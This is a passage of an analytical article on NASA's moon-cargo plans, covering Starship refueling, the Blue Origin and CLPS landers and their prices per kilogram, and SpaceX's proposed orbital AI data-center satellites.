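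Even after SpaceX catches a ship, the heat shield may keep it from flying again quickly. White streaks on the shield after Flight 13 suggested that hot gas had got in between the tiles. Astronomy's *SpaceX launches Starship test flight ‘lucky number 13’* cites reporting by Eric Berger of Ars Technica, who found outside experts, including former NASA heat shield researcher Dan Rasky, skeptical that such tiles can ever allow quick, cheap reuse. SpaceX should soon know more, because it now has a ship back from orbit to inspect. The lander won't need a heat shield, because it never returns to Earth, but the tankers will. If SpaceX has to repair or replace each tanker after a flight, refueling will be slow and expensive.

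Flights are at least becoming more frequent. The gaps between launches since May were 63, 66 and 46 days. *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (Lausson, 2026) reports that SpaceX has test-fired the next ship's six engines and aims to launch Flight 16 on 16 December at the earliest. A launch that day would come 33 days after the last one, the shortest gap yet.

One launch every 33 days would still be much too slow for a moon landing, because launching ten tankers would take about 11 months. A landing with ten tankers, a depot and a lander needs 12 Starship launches, more than SpaceX made in 2025 and 2026 combined.

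### Moving propellant between ships

By early December 2026 SpaceX had not transferred propellant from one Starship to another. The closest it had come was on Flight 3 in 2024, when it moved about five tonnes of liquid oxygen between two tanks inside the same ship. NASASpaceflight (2024) reported that NASA considered the test a success. The test showed that the liquid will flow between tanks in weightlessness, but it did not involve docking, and it moved less than 1% of the propellant needed for a moon landing.

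The full operation is difficult partly because liquid doesn't settle at the bottom of a tank in orbit, so the ships have to push themselves gently forward to gather it at the outlet. The propellant must also stay colder than about −150°C, but sunlight constantly warms the tanks. Propellant that boils is usually vented into space, and Spaceflight Now noted that SpaceX hasn't said publicly how it will limit these losses.

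The number of tankers needed depends on how often SpaceX can launch as well as on how much each tanker carries, because propellant evaporates from the depot between deliveries. Suppose a depot lost 20 tonnes a week, an invented figure. If a tanker delivered 100 tonnes every week, 80 tonnes of each load would remain when the next one arrived. If a tanker came every five weeks, about the current pace, the whole load would evaporate before the next delivery, and the depot would never fill.

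The Mars Tax notes that NASA's inspector general found SpaceX still had to show it could get a launch pad ready for reuse in 12 to 24 days. Two pads working at that rate would allow a launch every six to 12 days, close to the planned weekly pace. SpaceX is building five pads in Texas and Florida, so it may have some spare capacity if it can bring them all into use.

For the first ship-to-ship test, SpaceX plans to launch one Starship and leave it in orbit for an extended time to see how it holds up and how much propellant it loses. A second ship will then meet it, using the same type of sensor that guides SpaceX's Dragon capsules to the space station, and transfer propellant. Version 3 ships have docking ports for this transfer, Astronomy reported. Flight 15 gave SpaceX nearly a day of experience with keeping a ship in orbit.

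SpaceX and NASA planned the test for 2025, then moved it to 2026. It will almost certainly slip into 2027, because it needs two launches and only one more flight is scheduled for 2026. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed propellant storage and transfer as a top risk to the lander, according to Payload.

### The lander contract and its missed dates

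SpaceX is developing the lander under NASA's Human Landing System (HLS) program. NASA chose SpaceX over Blue Origin and Dynetics in April 2021, for $2.9 billion. The agency would normally have picked two companies at this stage, but Congress had provided only a quarter of the $3.4 billion NASA wanted for landers that year, and SpaceX's bid was by far the lowest. NASA added a second landing in 2022. With later changes, the contract is now worth up to $4.5 billion, of which SpaceX had received about $2.7 billion by late 2025.

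The contract's price had grown by only $253 million, or 6%, according to ISS Tracker's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*. Like the CLPS orders, the contract has a fixed price, which NASA pays in stages as SpaceX completes agreed milestones.

The landing date has slipped repeatedly. When NASA chose Starship, it was aiming for 2024, a date its own officials doubted. It moved the landing to 2025 after the losing bidders' protest and lawsuit, and by December 2024 it expected to land in mid-2027. SpaceX was not responsible for all of the delay. The Space Review's *The (possibly) great lunar lander race* (2025) attributes much of it to Artemis II, which NASA postponed after finding unexpected wear on Orion's heat shield.

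By the autumn of 2025, the lander had become the main worry. Paul Hill, a member of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel who had visited SpaceX's Texas site that August, told a public hearing that the lander "could be years late" for a 2027 landing. On 20 October, Sean Duffy, NASA's acting administrator, said on television that SpaceX was behind schedule and that he was opening the contract to other companies. "Whatever one can get us there first, we're going to take," he said, according to Via Satellite's *NASA Acting Admin Duffy Says SpaceX is Delayed on Moon Lander*.

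NASA gave SpaceX and Blue Origin nine days to propose faster approaches and said it would ask the rest of the industry for ideas, but it didn't cancel any contracts. Musk responded by insulting Duffy. SpaceX then published a defense, saying it had completed 49 milestones, most of them on time or early, including tests of the landing legs, airlock and elevator. It also offered NASA a simpler mission plan but didn't make the details public.

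The 49 milestones are real progress, but SpaceX didn't say how many the contract contains. The company had received 60% of the money before attempting the ship-to-ship transfer or a moon landing, which are probably the two hardest parts of the job.

#### The inspector general's report

On 10 March 2026, NASA's inspector general published a review of both companies' landers. The inspector general found that Starship had been delayed by at least two years since 2021 and expected further delays. The lander would "not be ready for a June 2027 lunar landing", according to the summary quoted in NASA Watch's *OIG Report* (2026). The inspector general credited NASA with controlling costs, but expects the agency to spend more than $18 billion on both companies' landers through fiscal 2030, according to NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*.

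NASA's safety panel was harsher, calling a Starship landing with people aboard in the next few years "daunting and, to the Panel, probably not achievable" (quoted in jatan.space's *Everything you should know and track about NASA’s Apollo-style Artemis rejig*). The panel made that assessment before Starship had reached orbit. Flights since then have removed some of the panel's reasons for doubt, but not the largest one, refueling.

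#### Artemis III becomes a rehearsal

On 27 February 2026, shortly before the inspector general's report came out, Isaacman changed Artemis III from the first landing to a test in Earth orbit in 2027. Artemis IV is now to make the first landing in 2028, with a second that year on Artemis V if all goes well. Under the old plan, astronauts would have boarded the lander for the first time on the mission that took them to the surface. Hackaday's *New Artemis Plan Returns To Apollo Playbook* (2026) describes this as a high risk even in the best circumstances.

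On the new Artemis III, Orion will dock with one or both companies' landers several times, and the crew will go aboard. *Roadmap for long-term exploration of the Moon, Mars, and beyond* (Glaze, 2026) lists a separate propellant transfer demonstration in support of the mission, so Artemis III can go ahead without a full tank. NASA presented the details in October but still had no firm launch date, according to *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026).

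At the same event, on 23 October, NASA said that it wouldn't choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers until tests made one of them the obvious choice (CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026)). SpaceX, which had held the contract for the first two landings since 2022, now has to compete for the first one. This is sensible because NASA no longer depends on a single company, but the agency has to keep preparing for two very different missions until a late stage.

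### When a Starship might land on the moon

SpaceX must land on the moon without a crew before the first crewed landing, which NASA still wants in 2028. The inspector general's report gave the end of 2026 as the date for the uncrewed landing, ISS Tracker reported, and SpaceX told investors it was aiming for March 2027. Neither date looks realistic. At one launch every 33 days, SpaceX would have about four flights by the end of March to test propellant transfer, fill a lander and send it to the moon. Earlier in 2026, jatan.space complained that neither SpaceX nor NASA had given a firm date.

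The test landing will be easier than a real mission. SpaceX's original contract required only a "skeleton" version of the vehicle, according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). NASA later required it to lift off again and fire its engines, though not to reach orbit. The test ship doesn't need life support, airlocks or an elevator. A lighter ship needs fewer tankers, so SpaceX could pass this test without a full refueling campaign.

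The inspector general objected to these omissions out of concern for the astronauts. Most of them don't matter for cargo, because a cargo ship has no crew to keep alive and never has to leave the moon. The missing elevator does matter, because the ship can't unload without one. So does the reduced weight, since a lander carrying 100 tonnes will handle differently.

The other concern is Starship's height. Near the south pole, the ground slopes by up to 20 degrees in places, while NASA's limit for the lander's tilt is eight degrees. The inspector general warned that Starship could keep moving after touchdown and fall over. It is about six times as tall as it is wide, which makes it more likely to tip than a squat lander. By the time a cargo ship lands, it has burned most of the propellant in its lower half, and up to 100 tonnes of freight sits near the top. Wide legs and heavy engines at the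 bottom would help. So would a flat site, which a base could prepare in advance, but the first few ships will have to land without one.

### Large loads against many launches

SpaceX argues for Starship on size and price. In late 2025 it offered cargo flights to the moon, starting in 2028, for $100 million per tonne, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX Details 49 Milestones Completed for Starship Moon Lander* (2025). That is $100,000 per kilogram, about an eighth of what NASA would pay per kilogram for the small landers it ordered in June, assuming they carry average first-phase loads.

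Even so, the price is too high for the base NASA has in mind. A full ship would cost $10 billion at this rate, the entire ceiling of CLPS 2. The 210 tonnes NASA wants to land in the second and third phases would cost $21 billion. SpaceX either meant the price for customers with a tonne or two to send or expects to lower it.

If a full delivery to the moon takes 12 Starship launches and each costs SpaceX $100 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the launches would cost $1.2 billion. For 100 tonnes of cargo, that is $12 million per tonne, excluding the price of the lander, which stays on the moon. The result depends heavily on reuse. If SpaceX loses a booster or has to rebuild a tanker after every flight, the cost per launch goes up, and the cost of each landing goes up by 12 times as much.

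Critics think NASA bought the wrong vehicle. "The Mars Tax" argues that Starship is a Mars rocket adapted for a job that needs only a simple lander. On this view, the huge payload, the refueling and the tall elevator all follow from SpaceX's plans for Mars, and they cause delays and add risk for NASA. The essay also points out that NASA is funding less than a fifth of Starship's development, so it has little power to change the design.

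China has a simpler plan for reaching the moon. On 23 October 2026, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman credited China with a "credible two-launch architecture" that could put astronauts there within three years (Cowing, 2026). Charlie Bolden, who ran NASA from 2009 to 2017, asked in 2025 how the agency had ended up needing 11 launches to get one crew to the moon. In testimony published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Michael Griffin, another former administrator, proposed a lunar mission using systems that exist now or soon will.

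SpaceX has attacked some of these critics personally. Jim Bridenstine, NASA's administrator during Trump's first term, told the Senate in September 2025 that the US was "highly unlikely" to land before China. SpaceX called him a paid lobbyist working for its rivals. He does lobby for space companies, but The Space Review checked the filings and found that his largest client, United Launch Alliance, wasn't building a lander. NASA's safety panel and inspector general had also raised similar concerns.

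The criticism is strongest when the goal is to get two astronauts to the surface quickly. Two people and their equipment need far less than 100 tonnes of capacity, and every extra launch adds another chance of delay. But a base needs heavy cargo, and The Mars Tax accepts that Starship could be useful for building one later. A cargo ship also avoids some of the inspector general's most serious concerns, such as whether astronauts can take manual control and what happens if the elevator breaks while they are outside.

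For cargo, SpaceX also has a little more time. NASA plans to land only about four tonnes before the second phase begins in 2029, and smaller landers can carry that. The second phase's 60 tonnes would suit Starship much better. But NASA has to design power stations and vehicles to fit a particular lander well before launch, so it can't wait until 2029 to find out whether Starship's refueling works.

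## Blue Origin and the six other competitors

While SpaceX works on refueling, Blue Origin has been winning NASA's orders for heavy cargo. By November 2026 it had agreed to land a set of cameras, the VIPER ice-mapping rover, two vehicles for astronauts and the rover PROMISE. These orders could be worth about $900 million in all. But Blue Origin has never landed anything on the moon, and its rocket hasn't flown since April.

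### Blue Moon Mark 1

Blue Moon Mark 1 is an uncrewed, one-way lander. It can carry about 3,000 kilograms, according to *What does Blue Origin’s New Glenn rocket explosion mean*, an issue of the lunar exploration newsletter Moon Monday. Some smaller landers, including Firefly's Blue Ghost, weigh less than that with full tanks. Blue Origin's large New Glenn rocket can send a Mark 1 to the moon in one launch, without refueling.

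The first Mark 1, called Endurance, will fly mainly as a test at Blue Origin's expense. It is to land on a ridge near Shackleton Crater. NASA is paying $6.1 million to send cameras that will film how the engine exhaust throws up dust. The agency awarded the camera order without competition because Mark 1 has enough thrust to show what a crewed lander would do to the ground. The only other NASA payload seems to be a small reflector for laser measurements. Moon Monday criticized NASA for leaving so much capacity unused on a flight to the south pole, where instruments could have looked for water.

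By August, Blue Origin had assembled the lander's structure, engines and electronics and completed tests in a vacuum chamber at the Johnson Space Center, NASA (2026) reported. One of the last remaining tests was loading the lander with very cold propellant. But by then Blue Origin had no rocket to launch it on.

### Two rovers and an explosion

On 26 May 2026 NASA ordered two small vehicles for astronauts, one from Astrolab for $219 million and one from Lunar Outpost for $220 million. Blue Origin is to deliver each on a separate Mark 1 lander. NASA has committed $188 million to the deliveries, which pays for finishing the mission designs and buying parts that take a long time to make. The $280.4 million in options covers the landings, according to isstracker.pl's *NASA selects four companies for initial moon base awards*.

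NASA didn't explain why it chose Blue Origin. The agency had limited each rover to one tonne, and most CLPS landers can't carry that much, as The Space Review's *Artemis and the blue micromoon* (2026) pointed out. Astrolab's rover weighs about 900 kilograms. NASA wants both rovers on the surface before the Artemis IV astronauts arrive in 2028.

Two days after the announcement, a New Glenn rocket exploded on its launch pad in Florida during an engine test. Nobody was hurt, but the blast badly damaged the pad, the only one Blue Origin has for New Glenn. New Glenn's previous flight, in April, had also gone wrong, because of a fault in the upper stage.

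According to The Space Review, SpaceX took 15 months to rebuild a pad after a similar explosion in 2016, but it had other pads to launch from in the meantime. NASA began looking for a different rocket for Endurance. *New Glenn Explosion Just Gave NASA a Headache* (Lapointe, 2026) quotes Isaacman on "de-coupling the lander from the launch vehicle and the pad itself". SpaceX's Falcon Heavy was an obvious candidate, but in Moon Monday's view Bezos and Musk were on too poor terms for that to happen.

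Blue Origin has recovered faster than many outsiders expected. Its chief executive, Dave Limp, promised a flight by the end of 2026, but in early November he told employees that the next New Glenn would fly in January 2027. He blamed delays in rebuilding the pad, caused partly by bad summer weather. The new date is only about ten days later than the previous target, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *蓝色起源新格伦火箭复飞推迟至2027年1月* (2026).

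The January flight may not carry Endurance, because Blue Origin also has commercial and military customers waiting. NASA's launch schedule gives only 2027 as the date for Endurance. Moon Monday expected the second half of the year, since the landing site has suitable light only at certain times.

Any further delay to Endurance will affect the orders that follow it. NASA will pay Blue Origin $190 million to deliver VIPER only if Endurance lands successfully, according to isstracker.pl's *Astrobotic delays Griffin-1 lander mission to mid-2026*. VIPER was due to launch in late 2027, but Moon Monday now considers the second half of 2028 the earliest realistic date. It also expects the astronaut rovers to be delayed until 2029, after the mission of the crew they are meant for.

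Blue Origin would have to land Endurance in 2027 and launch four more Mark 1s by the end of 2028 to meet NASA's dates. That would be an impressive pace for a lander that has never flown. The new launch pad schedule makes Moon Monday's forecast look slightly too pessimistic, but at least one of the four launches will probably slip into 2029.

### The larger Mark 2

Blue Origin is developing the Blue Moon Mark 2 lander, Starship's rival for the first crewed landing, under a 2023 NASA contract worth $3.4 billion. The company has also proposed a cargo version, which it said in 2023 could land up to 30 tonnes on a one-way trip. That is less than a third of what SpaceX promises for Starship but ten times the capacity of Mark 1.

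A Mark 2 crew landing would take at least four launches, according to Moon Monday, compared with a dozen or more for Starship. Fewer launches mean fewer chances for a delay, but all of Mark 2's launches depend on New Glenn. After the explosion, Eric Berger of Ars Technica found it hard to imagine a Mark 2 being ready for astronauts at any point in 2028.

NASA's inspector general also found gaps in Blue Origin's plans. The uncrewed test landing won't include the trip back up to lunar orbit, and in March the company hadn't settled how much manual control to give the crew. As with Starship, these gaps matter much less for cargo. Blue Origin does have one advantage over SpaceX, which has no smaller lander to practice with, because its engineers can use what they learn from each Mark 1 landing on Mark 2.

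### The landing record of the smaller companies

Of the four CLPS landers flown so far, three reached the surface, and one of those stayed upright.

| Flight | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Astrobotic, Peregrine | 2024 | Propulsion failure; never reached the moon |
| Intuitive Machines, Odysseus | 2024 | Landed but tipped over; partial success |
| Intuitive Machines, Athena | 2025 | Landed but tipped over; partial success |
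| Firefly, Blue Ghost Mission 1 | 2025 | Complete success |

In June 2026, NASA placed $590 million of orders with the same three companies. The orders are for two Peregrines from Astrobotic, a Blue Ghost from Firefly and a Nova-C from Intuitive Machines, which had flown that type twice, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Awards More CLPS Contracts, May Send Mars Rover Engineering Model*.

For that money, each lander will carry three small NASA instruments: a set of cameras like those on Endurance, a radiation monitor and a reflector about the size of a cookie. NASA may add more. Joel Kearns, a NASA science official, compared the plan to having weather stations in different places on Earth, NASA reported. The companies must also use updated versions of landers that have already flown, review an earlier mission and apply the lessons.

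Firefly is the only one of the three that has made a clean landing on the moon. Its next mission, planned for 2027, will attempt the first American landing on the far side. The lander will travel on top of Elytra, a Firefly spacecraft that stays in orbit. In 2028 another Elytra is to carry NASA's MoonFall survey drones to the moon, where they will separate and land on their own. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) is paying Firefly $75 million for the delivery, not including the launch, according to *NASA Awards Initial Moon Base Rover and Lander Contracts*.

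Intuitive Machines has landed badly twice, both times partly because of trouble with the instruments that measure height. Before its third flight, the company tested its descent sensors in a vacuum chamber at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, at the hottest and coldest temperatures they are likely to encounter. That flight, originally due in 2024, is now planned for early 2027. It is meant to land at Reiner Gamma, an area with an unusual magnetic field, far from the south pole.

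### Voyager's Griffin

Astrobotic is not on the list of eight CLPS 2 companies because Voyager Technologies bought it on 10 July 2026. Voyager took over its Peregrine and larger Griffin landers, and Griffin is due to fly next. It is due to land more than 1,100 pounds (about 500 kilograms) of cargo in Nobile Crater, near the south pole. The cargo includes a small Astrolab rover called FLIP, which will test driving technology for later vehicles.

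NASA originally hired Astrobotic to deliver VIPER on Griffin. In July 2024, after Peregrine's failure and delays to Griffin, the agency canceled VIPER but kept the $323 million delivery contract to at least test the lander. It later revived the rover and hired Blue Origin to deliver it. Astrobotic found other customers for the space VIPER had left on Griffin.

Griffin spent the summer of 2026 at JPL in California. Engineers spun it to find its center of mass, then simulated a launch by shaking it and exposing it to noise of up to 153 decibels. After that, they cycled it between 75°C and −100°C in a vacuum for about two weeks. Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) reports that the tests were complete by mid-October, when the lander was back in Pittsburgh for final assembly.

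Griffin is still officially due to launch in late 2026 on a Falcon Heavy. But in mid-November it still had to be shipped to Florida and prepared for launch, so the launch could easily slip into 2027. In May NASA had expected to launch three landers in 2026, and Griffin is the only one still scheduled for this year.

### Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and ispace-U.S.

The other three competitors have no moon landing to their name under CLPS, and what they will offer is less clear.

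- **Lockheed Martin** proposed a lander called McCandless for the first CLPS contract, based on its successful Mars landers, and could offer an updated version.
- **Northrop Grumman**, whose predecessor Grumman built the Apollo lunar module, is adapting power equipment and electronics from the Gateway station for use on the surface, but it would still need a modern lander to carry them.
- **ispace-U.S.** can offer ULTRA, a lander with a capacity of about 500 kilograms, although its Japanese parent company crashed both of the landers it sent to the moon, in 2023 and 2025.

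### What a kilogram costs

Blue Origin's rover deliveries make a good example because NASA has published the full price. The calculation assumes that the agency takes up every option:

price per landing = ($188 million + $280.4 million) ÷ 2 = $234.2 million

price per kilogram = $234.2 million ÷ 3,000 kg = about $78,000

That price assumes a full load. A one-tonne rover uses only a third of the capacity, so NASA is paying about $234,000 per kilogram. One Mark 1 could carry the weight of both rovers, though they might not fit side by side. NASA is paying for a separate landing for each, which means a single crash can't destroy both.

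The two contracts to deliver VIPER can be compared more directly, because they were for the same 450-kilogram rover. Astrobotic's contract came to about $718,000 per kilogram of rover and Blue Origin's to $422,000. Bezos can afford to subsidize Blue Origin's landings, so the company may be charging less than they cost, and its later prices could be higher.

The table gives prices per kilogram for full landers. For Starship it uses the price SpaceX advertised in late 2025.

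| Lander | Company | Payload | Price per delivery | Price per kilogram | Flights to the moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-C | Intuitive Machines | About 130 kg in its original version | $148 million | $1.1 million | Two; both tipped over |
| Peregrine | Voyager | No figure for the updated version | $149 million | Unknown | One; failed on the way |
| Blue Ghost | Firefly | No figure for the updated version | $144 million | Unknown | One; successful |
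| Griffin | Voyager | About 500 kg | $323 million | $646,000 | None |
| ULTRA | ispace-U.S. | About 500 kg | No NASA price | Unknown | None |
| Blue Moon Mark 1 | Blue Origin | About 3,000 kg | $234 million | $78,000 | None |
| Blue Moon Mark 2, cargo | Blue Origin | Up to 30,000 kg | No price | Unknown | None |
| Starship, cargo | SpaceX | Up to 100,000 kg | $100 million per tonne | $100,000 | None |

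Bigger landers are generally much cheaper per kilogram, but none that can carry 500 kilograms or more has flown to the moon, so their prices are untested. The small landers' prices at least come from companies that have sent landers there.

A full Mark 1 costs less per kilogram than Starship at SpaceX's advertised price. Delivering three tonnes would cost $234 million with Blue Origin and $300 million with SpaceX. For a single one-tonne rover, SpaceX would be cheaper, at $100 million, because SpaceX offers to sell space by the tonne, while NASA has to pay for a whole Mark 1. SpaceX could make money at that price only if it found other customers who wanted to land in the same place at the same time.

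### Does the biggest ship win?

SpaceX's best argument is that it could charge far less than its advertised price. At the illustrative $1.2 billion for 12 launches, one Starship delivery costs about as much as five Mark 1 landings, which could together carry 15 tonnes. Starship would therefore be cheaper for any load above 15 tonnes, even with most of the ship empty. With 22 launches, the break-even point rises to about 28 tonnes. Both figures leave out the cost of the Starship that stays on the moon, so the real break-even points are higher.

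NASA plans to land about four tonnes in the first phase, well below either figure. Two Mark 1s could carry that weight, but they couldn't deliver it to all the places where NASA wants to work, because Reiner Gamma, the far side and the south pole are hundreds or thousands of kilometers apart. One Starship would be worse still, because it would put everything at a single site.

The case for small landers is strong for now, but it has limits. The landers that have already flown can carry instruments but not a one-tonne rover, and neither Griffin nor ULTRA can carry one either. VIPER, PROMISE and the two astronaut rovers together weigh roughly 3.3 tonnes, assuming PROMISE weighs about as much as the Mars rovers it comes from. NASA has therefore assigned most of its early cargo, by weight, to one lander that hasn't flown yet.

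Starship becomes more competitive in the second phase, when NASA wants to land 60 tonnes. That would take 20 Mark 1 flights and cost about $4.7 billion, while a single Starship could carry it all. NASA wouldn't want to send everything at once, because it will design and build the equipment over several years and one accident would destroy it all. But two or three Starship flights with 20 to 30 tonnes each could still be cheaper than using Mark 1, if refueling works and needs about a dozen launches. NASA's target for cargo landers in that phase is five tonnes, more than a Mark 1 can carry. Starship's real competitor for heavy loads is therefore the cargo version of Mark 2, which has no published price.

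### Why NASA wants several suppliers

The VIPER rover's delays show why NASA doesn't want to depend on one company. When Astrobotic had problems, NASA could move the rover to Blue Origin. Then Blue Origin's rocket exploded, and the rover had to wait again. If NASA had ordered all its landings from Blue Origin, the accident would have stopped the whole program. Instead, Voyager, Firefly and Intuitive Machines could keep working on their landings.

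Isaacman also has an economic reason for wanting several of almost everything, in versions that companies can produce faster. He argued in May that building one "exquisite" rover would do nothing to stimulate a lunar economy. Competition should also keep prices down, especially if SpaceX and Blue Origin both have large cargo landers to sell.

The drawback is that each company gets less practice. Intuitive Machines flew once in 2024 and once in 2025, and won't fly again until 2027. A single supplier could fly several times a year and correct its mistakes sooner. NASA is trying to make up for this by opening its test facilities to the companies and lending them its experts. García-Galán said the agency was offering "whatever it takes to make them successful", The Space Review reported.

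Several of SpaceX's competitors also rely on its rockets. Falcon 9 launched most of the early CLPS landers, and Griffin needs a Falcon Heavy, so a problem that grounded the Falcon rockets could delay several competitors at once. SpaceX is already phasing out Falcon 9 launches in favor of Starship, according to 凤凰网, so companies bidding against it for later deliveries may also have to find another rocket. NASA has begun to spread that risk. Its November launch orders include New Glenn and Relativity Space's Terran R for some missions, as well as Falcon 9.

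## SpaceX's planned AI satellites

NASA's cargo orders would use only a small part of the launch capacity SpaceX hopes to build. The company wants to use far more of it for its planned AI satellites, each a small solar-powered data center. By early December 2026, SpaceX had published a design and picked chips from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI processors, but it hadn't launched an AI satellite.

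### Why put computers in orbit?

Builders of AI data centers often wait years for a grid connection. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, SpaceX argues that data centers are growing much faster than the power supply. US electricity generation barely grew between 2008 and 2023 and has grown by less than 3% a year since.

A satellite makes its own power with solar panels. Some orbits follow the line between day and night, so the panels face the sun almost all the time, with no clouds or air in the way. SpaceX estimates that a panel there yields more than five times as much energy as one of the same size on the ground. The satellite also needs no land or cooling water, and its noise doesn't disturb any neighbors. SpaceX needs licenses for its launches and radio links, so it would deal with a few national regulators instead of many local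 ones.

SpaceX's record on the ground somewhat weakens the argument for orbital data centers. It opened the first part of its Colossus data center in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91. By its estimate, a 100-megawatt site usually takes the industry about two years. The two complexes now provide about 1 gigawatt, and the company aims to have 5 to 10 gigawatts on the ground by 2027, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026). If it can grow that fast on Earth, it doesn't need data centers in orbit yet, though it would later if suitable sites and power ran short.

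### The AI1 satellite

Musk presented the first design, AI1, in a video on 8 June 2026, days before SpaceX went public. Its solar panels span 230 feet (70 meters), and its computers use 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, according to *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite*, a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald. TechSpot gives a height of 20 meters, an orbit at 600 kilometers and a power density of roughly 70 kilowatts per ton, which implies a mass of about two tons. Musk compared the satellite's power use to that of one Nvidia GB300 rack, a cabinet with 72 AI chips. Each satellite would therefore do about as much computing as one rack, while a data center may hold thousands of racks.

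Musk thinks AI1 will be easier to design than a Starlink satellite. He described it as "essentially a lot of solar cells, a radiator" and some laser links, without Starlink's complicated antennas.

The panels produce 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter (Quartz, 2026), so they cover 600 square meters, a bit more than two tennis courts. Good space-grade cells would produce more per square meter; van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, assumes 400 watts. SpaceX has probably chosen cheaper cells and accepted larger wings, which makes sense if it wants to build enormous numbers of satellites. At peak load the computers would use all the panels' power, leaving none for pumps or lasers, so the satellite presumably has batteries to cover short bursts.

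### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. On Earth, air or water carries it away. In a vacuum, the satellite can only radiate it into space as infrared light, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate:

heat radiated per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

The temperature is in kelvin, and the emissivity measures how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. With an emissivity of 0.9, a radiator at 300 kelvin (27°C) emits about 413 watts per square meter from each side, or about 830 from both. A satellite using 135 kilowatts, halfway between AI1's average and its peak, would need about 160 square meters of radiator, and more if the radiator absorbs sunlight.

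AI1's radiators cover no more than 110 square meters, according to Space Daily's *When SpaceX described a million AI data-center satellites* (2026). The design could still work, because the heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a slightly warmer radiator can be much smaller.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed from both sides | Area needed for 135 kW |
|---|---|---|
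| 300 K (27°C) | 830 W per square meter | 160 square meters |
| 331 K (58°C) | 1,230 W per square meter | 110 square meters |
| 370 K (97°C) | 1,910 W per square meter | 71 square meters |

The radiator would run at about 58°C, or 67°C at peak load, if SpaceX's figure of 110 square meters is the area of one side of the panel. If it is the combined area of both sides, the radiator would have to run at about 120°C, which is too hot for the chips.

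The last row uses 370 kelvin (97°C) because Musk wrote in January that AI chips are designed to work at that temperature, van Berkel reports. A radiator has to be cooler than the chips, or heat won't flow to it. AI1's apparent 58°C leaves a reasonable margin. The Earth and the sun will reduce that margin by warming the radiator, though SpaceX can limit heating from the sun by keeping the panel edge-on to it.

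Griessel reported that Musk has called the argument over radiators "bizarre" because SpaceX already cools thousands of satellites. The arithmetic mostly supports him. The International Space Station pumps liquid through large radiators to shed about 70 kilowatts, roughly half the heat that SpaceX's planned satellite would have to shed. But the station weighs 400 tonnes and has a crew who can repair it, while the satellite would weigh two tonnes and could not be repaired. The design has spare pumping loops and shielding against tiny meteoroids, but a leak could still shut down the whole satellite if both failed.

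### Radiation and repairs

Fast particles in orbit wear out electronics and can flip bits, which corrupts data. Satellite makers traditionally use radiation-hardened chips, but van Berkel rules these out for AI because they are expensive and several generations behind.

Google tested the alternative of shielding ordinary chips and tolerating some errors. Its engineers fired a proton beam at one of Google's AI chips. They estimated that behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, a chip would receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. They judged that dose acceptable and found similar tests of the memory encouraging. Software can catch many of the flipped bits. The results are good news for SpaceX, but they come from a beam on Earth and give little indication of how often thousands of chips working together would have to stop and recover.

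Technicians can replace a chip that fails on the ground but not one that fails in orbit. SpaceX plans to run the hardware hard before launch to find early failures, then move work to other satellites when something breaks. Satellites in low orbit are designed to last about five years, van Berkel notes. AI chips go out of date in about the same time, so SpaceX's main loss would be the power supply and cooling. The owner of a data center on the ground can keep both and install new chips.

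### Answering questions is easier than training

A signal takes about two milliseconds to reach a satellite 600 kilometers directly overhead. Even if a few other satellites relayed the signal, a person using a chatbot would hardly notice the delay. Connecting the satellites to each other is a harder problem.

Running a trained model, called inference, often requires only one rack. Training a leading model requires hundreds of thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. In one analysis van Berkel cites, communication took up 20% to 50% of training time even in ordinary data centers. He compares networks by their bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that half the machines can send to the other half. For N racks or satellites connected by links of speed B, he gives:

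- data center on the ground: ½ × N × W × B, where W is the number of links per rack
- satellites in a flat grid: N^(1/2) × B
- satellites in a cube: N^(2/3) × B

A 1-gigawatt system has about 8,000 racks or satellites. If every link has the same speed, B, and each rack has only one, the ground network could carry 4,000 × B, compared with 400 × B for the cube and 89 × B for the grid. Real racks have many links, so the actual gap is wider. The satellites' links are also slower than the racks'. Starlink's lasers carry up to 100 gigabits per second. Google hopes to reach up to 10 terabits per second, but only between satellites flying a few hundred meters apart.

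Van Berkel concludes that inference in orbit may be feasible but that training the largest models there is unlikely to compete with training them on the ground. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* also questions the comparison with a GB300 rack, which isn't meant to work as a standalone server. SpaceX seems to accept the limit on training. It gives inference as its example of work for the satellites, and Nvidia describes its new space hardware as a system for inference. Inference is still a large market, but SpaceX would have to keep building data centers on the ground to train Grok.

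### A million satellites

SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million AI satellites and received it in November (MadRobot, *SpaceX wins US approval to launch 1 million AI data centre satellites*, 2026). The satellites would orbit between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up and communicate by laser (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX named the network Starmind in June (Wall, *Another 'Star' is born*, 2026).

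If each satellite averages 120 kilowatts, then:

1,000,000 × 120 kilowatts = 120 gigawatts

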